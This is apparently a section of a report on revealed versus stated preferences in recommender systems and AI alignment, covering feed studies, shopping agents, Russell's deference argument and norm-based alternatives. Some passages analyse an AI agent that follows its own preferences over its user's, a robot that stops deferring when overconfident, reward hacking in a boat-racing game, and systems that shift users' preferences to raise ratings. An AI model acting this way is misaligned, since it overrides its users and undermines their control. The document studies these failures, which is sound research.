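*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compares free-form descriptions of what users like with records of which items they had interacted with. The usual way to use such records is collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked. Predictions from text were much better for new users, who have little history, and remained competitive as the histories grew. Combining the two kinds of evidence worked best.

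This is compatible with Ellis and Huang's result, because their lotteries differed only in amounts and probabilities, and they chose some questions to reveal how people handle risk. A click on a novel is much harder to interpret because the reader may have liked the author, the setting or the cover, and it may take dozens of clicks to find out which. If she writes "slow stories about the sea, no romance", the system can apply her description even to a book nobody has opened yet.

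The descriptions can also draw on past behaviour, since researchers in this field often have a language model write them from reviews that people have posted. Someone reviewing a book she has just finished knows her own reaction better than someone trying to state a general rule about lotteries knows theirs. So it may be more useful to compare evidence that is specific to the decision with evidence that isn't than to compare words with acts. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), a language model turned people's descriptions of jobs they might do into numerical utilities, which the researchers used to assign the jobs.

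### Two selves on one app

More accurate predictions of behaviour are less desirable when people regret what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a social media company to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing it may have trouble leaving.

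Suppose Nina stays interested for 10 posts on average, and her reflective self gets a value of 2 from each of them. Each post also takes time that she could have spent on something worth 1, so those 10 posts leave her 10 better off. Every post after that leaves her 1 worse off. She can leave only when a post fails to grip her impulsive self. If each post grips her with probability p, she will see p/(1 − p) more posts on average after she loses interest.

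| Chance that a post grips her | Average number of posts seen | Net benefit to her reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 92% | 0 | 0 (she stops opening the app) |

The company can measure only the middle column. As it makes its posts more gripping, it sees Nina stay longer and longer, until one day she quits. If it had instead found content that kept her reflective self interested for 19 posts, it would have seen the same rise from 10 to 19, but her benefit would have been 19. The company can't tell from the length of her visits which of these happened. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company is trying to make its users better off, so the problem doesn't come from greed.

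Gripping posts can sometimes be good for her. Suppose they are also worth a little more, so that the value of a post rises steadily from 2 towards 2.4 as the chance of gripping her rises from 0% towards 100%. Her benefit then rises from 10 at 0% to 11 at 50%, but falls to 9.2 at 80%. Stopping at 50% would be best for her, but the company would have an incentive to continue because her visits would keep getting longer.

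Nina's decision to open the app comes from her reflective self, so it is better evidence of what she values than the length of her visit. But she keeps coming back as long as she gains anything at all, so her visits look the same whether her benefit is 10 or 1, and they reveal a problem only once the benefit is gone.

The model shows that use can rise while benefit falls, but not how often this happens. Consistent with this, people paid to leave Facebook reported feeling better. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. An economist makes a similar assumption when trusting Nina's plan on Monday to fill in her pension form over her delay on Friday. This assumption seems right for someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling the app, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys an aimless evening and feels slightly guilty afterwards.

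### A Twitter feed ranked by what users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected two sets of posts for each user: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten latest from accounts they followed. The algorithm picked posts largely by predicting what users would reply to, share or linger on. The users then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

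Twitter's algorithm showed people posts that were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological feed. The gap in anger was about half a standard deviation, and three-quarters for political posts. Readers thought worse of the other side after seeing the algorithm's posts. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with this algorithm, so their behaviour showed a preference for it. When asked, however, they preferred its posts only very slightly, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they preferred the political posts from the chronological feed.

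Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed based on the answers would have looked like. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more like it, then kept the top ten of about twenty. The posts in this feed were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's.

But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. For example, a Democrat would have seen fewer Republicans insulting Democrats, but about as many Democrats insulting Republicans. Compared with Twitter's feed, the new one also made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

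Whether this makes the feed worse depends on what the feed is for. A user who says which posts she wants to see is answering mainly as a consumer, so her answer may leave out views she holds as a citizen, such as that voters should hear from people they disagree with.

Nobody used the new feed, which Milli and colleagues built afterwards from only about twenty posts per person. An algorithm that favours angry posts had picked half of these, so there may have been few polite posts from the other side to choose from. When they broke ties by favouring posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. This suggests that a company could follow what users say they want and still add a public aim of its own. But it would have to survey users first, and they click far more often than they fill in surveys.

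### Follows, likes and replies

Behaviour doesn't always conflict with what people say they value. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about values such as caring for others, tradition and security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, and measured how well these matched the users' stated values on a scale from −1 to 1.

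The accounts that people followed on X matched their stated values moderately well, with a score of 0.30, but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts conflicted with those values, with a score of −0.15. The score was 0.41 for reposts, 0.25 for likes and −0.07 for replies among Democrats, and 0.28, 0.22 and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies matched stated values least in both groups, yet according to code that X published in 2023, the algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

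Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which people reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm then shows them more posts like those. They haven't tested this directly, and their figures for individual behaviour come from only 961 actions by 149 people. A repeat of the study also found a slight match between Republicans' values and what the algorithm promoted. But the explanation is plausible, and it would mean that people's replies do fit their values. Someone who tells a stranger that his joke is cruel is acting on her values, and the algorithm's mistake is to treat her reply as a sign that she wants more cruel jokes.

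It matters which behaviour a system learns from. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) sorts what users do by how deliberate it is and, separately, by how directly it expresses a preference. Sharing a link without opening it and bookmarking it are both actions, but the first is impulsive and the second is deliberate. The institute also counts a long watch time as deliberate, which is doubtful for someone like Nina.

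### Eighty thousand interviews

A record of what people do with an AI system rarely shows what they hope to get from it. Anthropic gives this as a reason for building an interviewing tool, since its earlier research had shown what people used Claude for but revealed much less about how it affected them. In December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the 80,508 who took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages.

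Claude asked people what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, followed up on their answers, and later sorted each person's main wish into a category. About 19% wanted to do better or more meaningful work, 14% wanted personal growth or better wellbeing, 14% wanted help managing their lives, and 11% wanted more free time. The follow-up questions changed some of the results, because many people began by talking about productivity but talked about their families when Claude asked what that would make possible. Someone who wants to automate her email may really want to cook dinner with her mother, but her usage record would show only the email.

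A deeper answer isn't necessarily truer. A person who likes being good at her job may still mention her family when an interviewer asks what her work is ultimately for, because that sounds better. We also can't easily tell what she would do with the time she saved. Some people said they had used theirs to take on more work.

The interviews also contain evidence that people's use of AI can conflict with their considered wishes. One user in South Korea talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult time, lost the friend, and called it "a stupid choice". A company that looked only at usage would have concluded that this user was satisfied. About 11% of people worried that AI was too agreeable, even though raters often reward sycophancy.

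With 80,508 people, chance alone would rarely move these percentages by more than about a third of a point, but a large sample doesn't correct for who is in it. Everyone interviewed already used Claude and had agreed to talk to it, so the 67% who were positive about AI can't represent the public. People who had tried AI and given up on it were largely missing. Anthropic separately surveyed Americans and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The two figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure the bias, but a developer who had only the first might badly misjudge public opinion.

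Claude also shaped the answers by asking about hopes before fears and by asking what AI would do "for you". That may be part of why only 9% put a benefit to society first, and it doesn't mean that the others cared little about society. The magic wand question let people say what they wanted without having to give anything up for it, so their answers are evidence of wants rather than of preferences in Hausman's sense. To learn whether someone would accept more mistakes in return for more free time, a researcher would have to ask her to choose.

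### When an AI agent makes the choice

Developers may soon find it harder to learn from behaviour, because more of the recorded choices will come from AI agents acting for people. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an agent that sometimes chooses as its user would and sometimes follows preferences of its own:

P(agent picks x) = α × P(user would pick x) + (1 − α) × P(agent would pick x by itself)

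Here α is the agent's compliance, the probability that it follows the user. The user and the agent each choose by the logit rule, using their own utilities.

Suppose Ruth's shopping agent has a compliance of one half, and its own ranking of eggs is the reverse of hers. The percentages below are adapted from an example by Suleymanov.

| Cartons in stock | Ruth would buy | Agent by itself would buy | Agent buys for Ruth |
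|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, free-range, caged | 50%, 33%, 17% | 17%, 33%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Organic, free-range | 60%, 40% | 33%, 67% | 47%, 53% |

Ruth is three times as likely to choose organic eggs as caged ones, but anyone who looked at a year of her receipts from a fully stocked shop would conclude that she doesn't care which eggs she gets.

The second row shows that the purchases are a mixture. If they came from a single set of utilities, the ratio of organic to free-range cartons would stay the same whatever else was in stock. Here it is 1 to 1 with caged eggs on the shelf and 7 to 8 without them. When the caged eggs sell out, the agent's own choices move mostly to free-range.

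A researcher who also has a record of Ruth's own choices can work out the compliance, α. She tries values of α, subtracts Ruth's share of the purchases for each one, and checks whether the remainder fits a single set of utilities. It fits only when α is one half, and the remainder then reflects the agent's own preferences.

Usually, though, the researcher will have only the agent's purchases. Suleymanov proves that with at least four options, she can almost always recover two sets of utilities and see how much they differ, but she can't tell which set is Ruth's. Suppose one agent follows Ruth 70% of the time. Another agent has Ruth's tastes, works for a user with the first agent's tastes, and follows that user only 30% of the time. Both agents produce the same pattern of purchases. To identify Ruth's utilities, the researcher has to make an assumption, such as that the agent obeys more often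 than not. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer likewise couldn't tell a person who usually gets what she wants from one who usually gets the opposite.

When the ratios never change, the purchases could come from an agent that shares Ruth's tastes, one that has different tastes but always obeys her, or one that ignores her completely. The difference between the first two matters if the agent ever becomes less obedient, because an agent that shares Ruth's tastes would still buy the eggs she likes, and one with different tastes might not.

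An agent's apparent preference may also be a misunderstanding. Ellis and Huang's agents got more than a quarter of people's choices wrong, with no sign that the agents had different preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) tries to separate misunderstanding from preference by asking a language model about its beliefs as well as recording its choices. Some of the model's bad choices came from false beliefs, and others from utilities that differ from the ones people want it to have.

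The mixing can get worse if developers train new agents on old purchases. Suppose Ruth's next agent learns from the fully stocked shop that she likes all three cartons equally, and again follows its own tastes half the time. It will buy organic eggs 25% of the time and caged eggs 42% of the time. An agent trained on those purchases will buy caged eggs 46% of the time, though Ruth's preferences haven't changed. Developers could slow this drift by recording who made each choice and having Ruth do her own shopping now and then. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, an agent learned as much from two informative choices as from a written prompt, so she might not have to do it often.

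## Whether human preferences are the right thing for AI to learn

Many AI researchers would say that an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences as well as it can. In their view, once Ruth's shopping agent has learned exactly how she ranks every carton of eggs, it should buy whatever she prefers, and the same applies to much larger tasks.

There is a good case for this view. Ruth usually knows more about her own life than a developer does, and an agent that acts on her preferences leaves her in charge of it. The developer doesn't have to decide whether price or the treatment of hens matters more, and so doesn't impose one answer on millions of users. Researchers can also test how well an agent has learned a person's preferences by comparing its predictions with that person's later choices, as Ellis and Huang did. It would be much harder to test whether an agent had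 made someone a better person.

### A machine that knows it might be wrong

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this view in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He relies on the uncertainty to keep people in control.

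Suppose Ruth's household robot finds a box of old papers. It estimates an 80% chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out would be worth 10 to her, and a 20% chance that they are letters she treasures, in which case throwing them out would be worth −10.

| What the robot does | Expected value to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Leaves the box alone | 0 |
| Throws it out without asking | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 |
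| Asks, if she always answers correctly | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Asks, if she answers wrongly one time in four | 0.8 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 10 = 5.5 |

The robot has a reason to ask Ruth, and to let her stop it, because she knows something it doesn't. It loses that reason if it thinks she answers wrongly more than one time in five. Whether it defers to her therefore depends on its model of her mistakes, which it can't learn from behaviour alone. It also won't ask if it is wrongly certain that the papers are rubbish.

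Russell's proposal helps when many reward functions fit the same behaviour, since a system that takes all of them into account will be more cautious than one that picks one. But the proposal leaves open whether satisfying Ruth's preferences is the right aim.

### Six things an AI system could follow

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system, each of which has hard cases. The first case below is Gabriel's, and most of the others involve people discussed earlier in this report.

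| Target | What the system does | A hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Told to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, an AI agent circles forever collecting points and never finishes the race |
| Intentions | What the user means it to do | A worker wants all her savings in her employer's shares, because she wrongly thinks they are safe |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Nina keeps scrolling through posts that her reflective self doesn't want |
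| Ideal preferences | What she would want if she were informed and rational | A swindler knows exactly what his fraud does to its victims and still wants help with it |
| Interests | What is best for her | A worker knowingly accepts a poorer retirement so that she can support her parents |
| Values | What is morally right, as she or society sees it | Most people in a country think it wrong to eat eggs, and Ruth wants an omelette |

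The later targets avoid some faults of the earlier ones, but they leave more for the system or its developer to decide. A system that serves a user's interests has to judge what is good for her, which a system that follows her instructions seldom has to do. Gabriel would combine the targets under a set of principles. He thinks developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, and that they don't have to find the true moral theory first.

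Gabriel also doubts that developers can avoid moral questions by having a system learn from human behaviour. Someone must still choose whose behaviour it learns from, and whether to leave out people who are cruel or fanatical. A defender of preferences could reply that learning from everyone is fairer than learning from a few chosen experts. That is often true, but it is a moral argument, so it supports Gabriel's point.

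### Preferences as evidence, not the goal

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should treat preferences as evidence of what people value, without making it their goal to satisfy them. The core of their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a ranking of options leaves out.
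2. People can't always weigh their values against each other, so they have no preference between some options.
3. A complete and consistent set of preferences can still be morally unacceptable.
4. AI systems should therefore follow norms that suit their social roles, and use preferences as information.

To see why the first premise matters, suppose two travellers both prefer the train to a plane. One worries about the climate and the other is afraid of flying. An AI agent that has only their rankings can't predict which of them would take a plane that ran on clean fuel. The example shows that an agent needs the reasons behind a ranking to extend it to new options. It doesn't show that preferences ignore values, because preferences in Hausman's sense already reflect everything a person cares about.

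A developer could try to supply the reasons by scoring each option on carbon, fear and so on, and learning how much each traveller cares about each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works for some values but oversimplifies others. To judge whether a research paper is novel, for example, someone has to compare it with everything already known in the field. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides.

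### When someone has no preference

The second premise concerns people who can't rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year in one country would make her prefer it. If the $100 makes no difference, she probably has no ranking of the two. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, so any two options must be either ranked or tied.

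Some experimental evidence suggests that people have no ranking between some options. Forcing people to choose would hide this, so Nielsen and Rigotti, in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say that they couldn't compare two options. They estimated each person's preferences from her answers and based her payment on the estimate. People rarely said they couldn't compare the options, but about 40% did so at least once. When Nielsen and Rigotti made people choose, they saw more inconsistencies and reversals. They also found indirect signs of missing rankings in up to 98% of people, although this figure depends on how they interpret people's choices.

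Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent must rank everything, because otherwise other people could exploit it. Suppose Maya can't rank a teaching job against a law job, whether the law job pays $80,000 or $79,000. She swaps the $80,000 law job for the teaching job, then swaps the teaching job for the $79,000 law job. Each swap seemed acceptable, but she ends up in the same law job earning $1,000 a year less.

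Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with the philosopher Elliott Thornley's rule of never accepting an option worse than one you have already turned down. Maya gave up the $80,000 law job, so she should refuse the $79,000 one. The rule prevents the exploitation without forcing her to rank law against teaching, though she has to remember what she has turned down.

An AI system that assumed Maya had a complete ranking might invent the missing part and then steer her towards law because its model gave law a slightly higher score. A better adviser would describe the two lives as accurately as it could and leave the choice to her.

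### Consistent but unacceptable

The third premise is the hardest for a defender of preferences to reject. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, covers how people should pursue their aims but not which aims they should have, so a swindler can follow it perfectly.

The usual reply is that the AI system should count the victims' preferences as well. That deals with most fraud, but the developer then has to compare gains and losses between people and decide what to do about spite. The developer also has to know which question people's answers should address before adding them up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy an AI system that generates copyrighted stories. The survey asks the right question for learning what people would enjoy, but not for deciding whether the system should be allowed to generate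 the stories, because the authors who own the copyright may deserve a veto.

But a defender of preferences could instead ask people which copyright rule they would want everyone to live under. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people might all prefer the veto once they understood its costs and benefits. So their third premise seems decisive against an AI system that satisfies only its own user's preferences, but it is much less decisive against a system that follows rules most people would prefer after careful thought. Their own proposal is fairly close to this second system.

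### What a good assistant would do

In place of preferences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with norms for its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. For a general assistant, they suggest starting from our idea of a good human assistant, who:

- doesn't assume she knows what the person wants, or that what he wanted in one situation applies in another
- helps him understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is better
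- respects his values, even when they conflict with his immediate request, and lets them change without manipulating him
- respects other people, so she might talk an angry man out of revenge and would refuse to harm anyone for him

They think developers already do something like this without saying so. When OpenAI's raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, they applied standards for an assistant, and many of their judgments had little to do with what they wanted for themselves. This fairly describes the raters' instructions, though some raters may have followed their own tastes anyway.

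Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate its norms, partly because they consider this more realistic than building a system that serves all of humanity impartially. No company has much incentive to build such a system, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. By contrast, a norm against helping with fraud can benefit companies and users who agree on little else.

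People might not agree on norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, persuasively, that people needn't share one system when its use hardly affects anyone else, and that they should find it easier to agree on a few rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. This is less reassuring because a developer would have to guess the result, just as an economist has to guess what Joe would choose in the cafeteria with perfect information and self-control.

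### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems to represent values in more detail than a ranking allows. They take the word "thick" from philosophy, where a thick concept both describes and evaluates. Calling someone honest, for example, describes how she behaves and also praises her. "Better" is a thin concept because it evaluates an option without describing what makes it better.

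A thick model is meant to distinguish values from passing tastes, addictions and social pressure. It is also meant to represent values and norms that people hold together, such as trust within a community, and to include the reasons for a value so that a system can apply it to new situations. For example, if a man asks for help with his health, an AI system with a thick model might find out that he wants energy and joy, and then it wouldn't give him a joyless plan for living as long as possible.

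Edelman and colleagues also criticise developers who write values down as ordinary text, such as "be fair", and leave the AI system to interpret it. A moderation system with a vague rule against slurs, for example, may ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a word for themselves. But they describe their own approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

Many developers have not thought much about what values are. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a substitute. They added the question about definitions only when they noticed how few papers gave one. They found the papers by looking at what cited four influential works on training AI systems with human feedback. That method would tend to turn up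 papers about preferences, but it doesn't explain the missing definitions.

A defender of preferences can still object that someone has to choose the norms or values and measure them. If a developer asks the public how an assistant should behave, the answers are stated preferences, with the same faults as other survey answers. Someone must also decide whether an evening spent scrolling or playing chess reflects an addiction or something the person values.

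Edelman and colleagues answer that people who study preferences already make such decisions without admitting it. A researcher could ask about endless comparisons, and to find out whether someone values integrity, they must already know that a choice between honesty and kindness is a good test. It is better to make these assumptions openly, where others can criticise them. But open assumptions can still be wrong, and thick models will need their own tests, such as whether people recognise their values in the model and accept its recommendations in cases they haven't considered.

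The economists Gans and Holden (2026) also ask this question in the title of their November working paper, *Are Revealed Preferences All You Need for AI Alignment?* If the question is taken literally, the answer must be no, because the same behaviour fits opposite preferences unless we assume something about how people err. With reasonable assumptions, choices may be all that Ruth's agent needs to buy her eggs, but they would not be enough for an agent that works for the swindler, however well it predicted what he would do.

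### When AI changes what people want

An AI system that talks to someone every day may change the preferences it is meant to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this possibility. Normally, the system's action affects only the state of the world. In the extended version, the current state, the person's current reward function and the system's action together determine both the next state and her next reward function. The same event can then be good by her earlier reward function and bad by her later one.

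Suppose a news app can show Nina balanced reports or angry ones for ten weeks. At first, she values a week of balanced news at 5 and a week of angry news at 2. After one week of angry news, her tastes change, and she values angry news at 10 and balanced news at 1.

| Whose ranking counts | Ten weeks of balanced news | Ten weeks of angry news |
|---|---|---|
| Nina's at the start | 50 | 20 |
| Nina's in each week as it happens | 50 | 2 + 9 × 10 = 92 |
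| Nina's after angry news has changed her | 10 | 100 |

A company that trained the app to raise Nina's weekly ratings would be training it to change her. Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods can systematically encourage this kind of questionable influence, even if nobody intends it.

The company could instead use only Nina's original ranking, but that would also count against an app that taught her to love opera. The table would look the same, and most people would want to allow that change. Asking what she would want with more information helps if she changes her mind because she has learned something, but not if her tastes simply drift, since neither version of Nina is then better informed. We need some other test to say that opera improved her life and angry news didn't, such as whether the app deceived her or whether she would have agreed to the change beforehand.

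Talking to an AI system for a month can change what people want from AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a study in which people talked to an AI system for 28 days and said, before and after, whom they would like to talk to about personal issues.

| What people talked to the AI about | Wanted AI for personal issues before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | 31.6% | 43.2% |
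| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal matters | 20.2% | 19.0% |

In the first group, most people still wanted to talk to a person, though the share fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. (The percentages add up to more than 100, so some people evidently wanted both.) Some may have found the AI system a better listener than they had expected, which would make their new preference better informed. But the researchers found that AI support was better only when people had chosen it, while their preferences shifted even when they hadn't chosen it. So for some people, the growing wish to confide in AI may not reflect any benefit from doing so.

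The change also depended on what people discussed, since the third group hardly changed. Other effects seem limited too. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults gave advice on dilemmas, some after talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and others after reading a fixed AI answer. The conversations shifted people's values towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people became more accepting of seeking care and friendship from chatbots during the study. Personalising the chatbots didn't make people more accepting of friendship with them, and people with personalised chatbots ended up slightly less accepting of seeking advice from them than the control group. None of these studies covers years of daily use, over which small changes might add up or fade.

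Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude that developers should worry less about satisfying people's present preferences and more about how AI systems change them. They want people's values to develop without manipulation, in ways those people would endorse on reflection. That seems a sensible aim for a system that will influence people whatever it does. But users would need to place a good deal of trust in a company that set out to guide how their values develop. Their later approval couldn't show that the company deserved that trust, because its system would have helped produce the approval.

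An assistant that tries to score well across all of a user's requests has an incentive to talk her into making easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest removing that incentive by building an assistant that compares different ways of carrying out the requests she makes, but does not rank one series of requests above another. It would then gain nothing by changing what she asks for. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such a system at scale.
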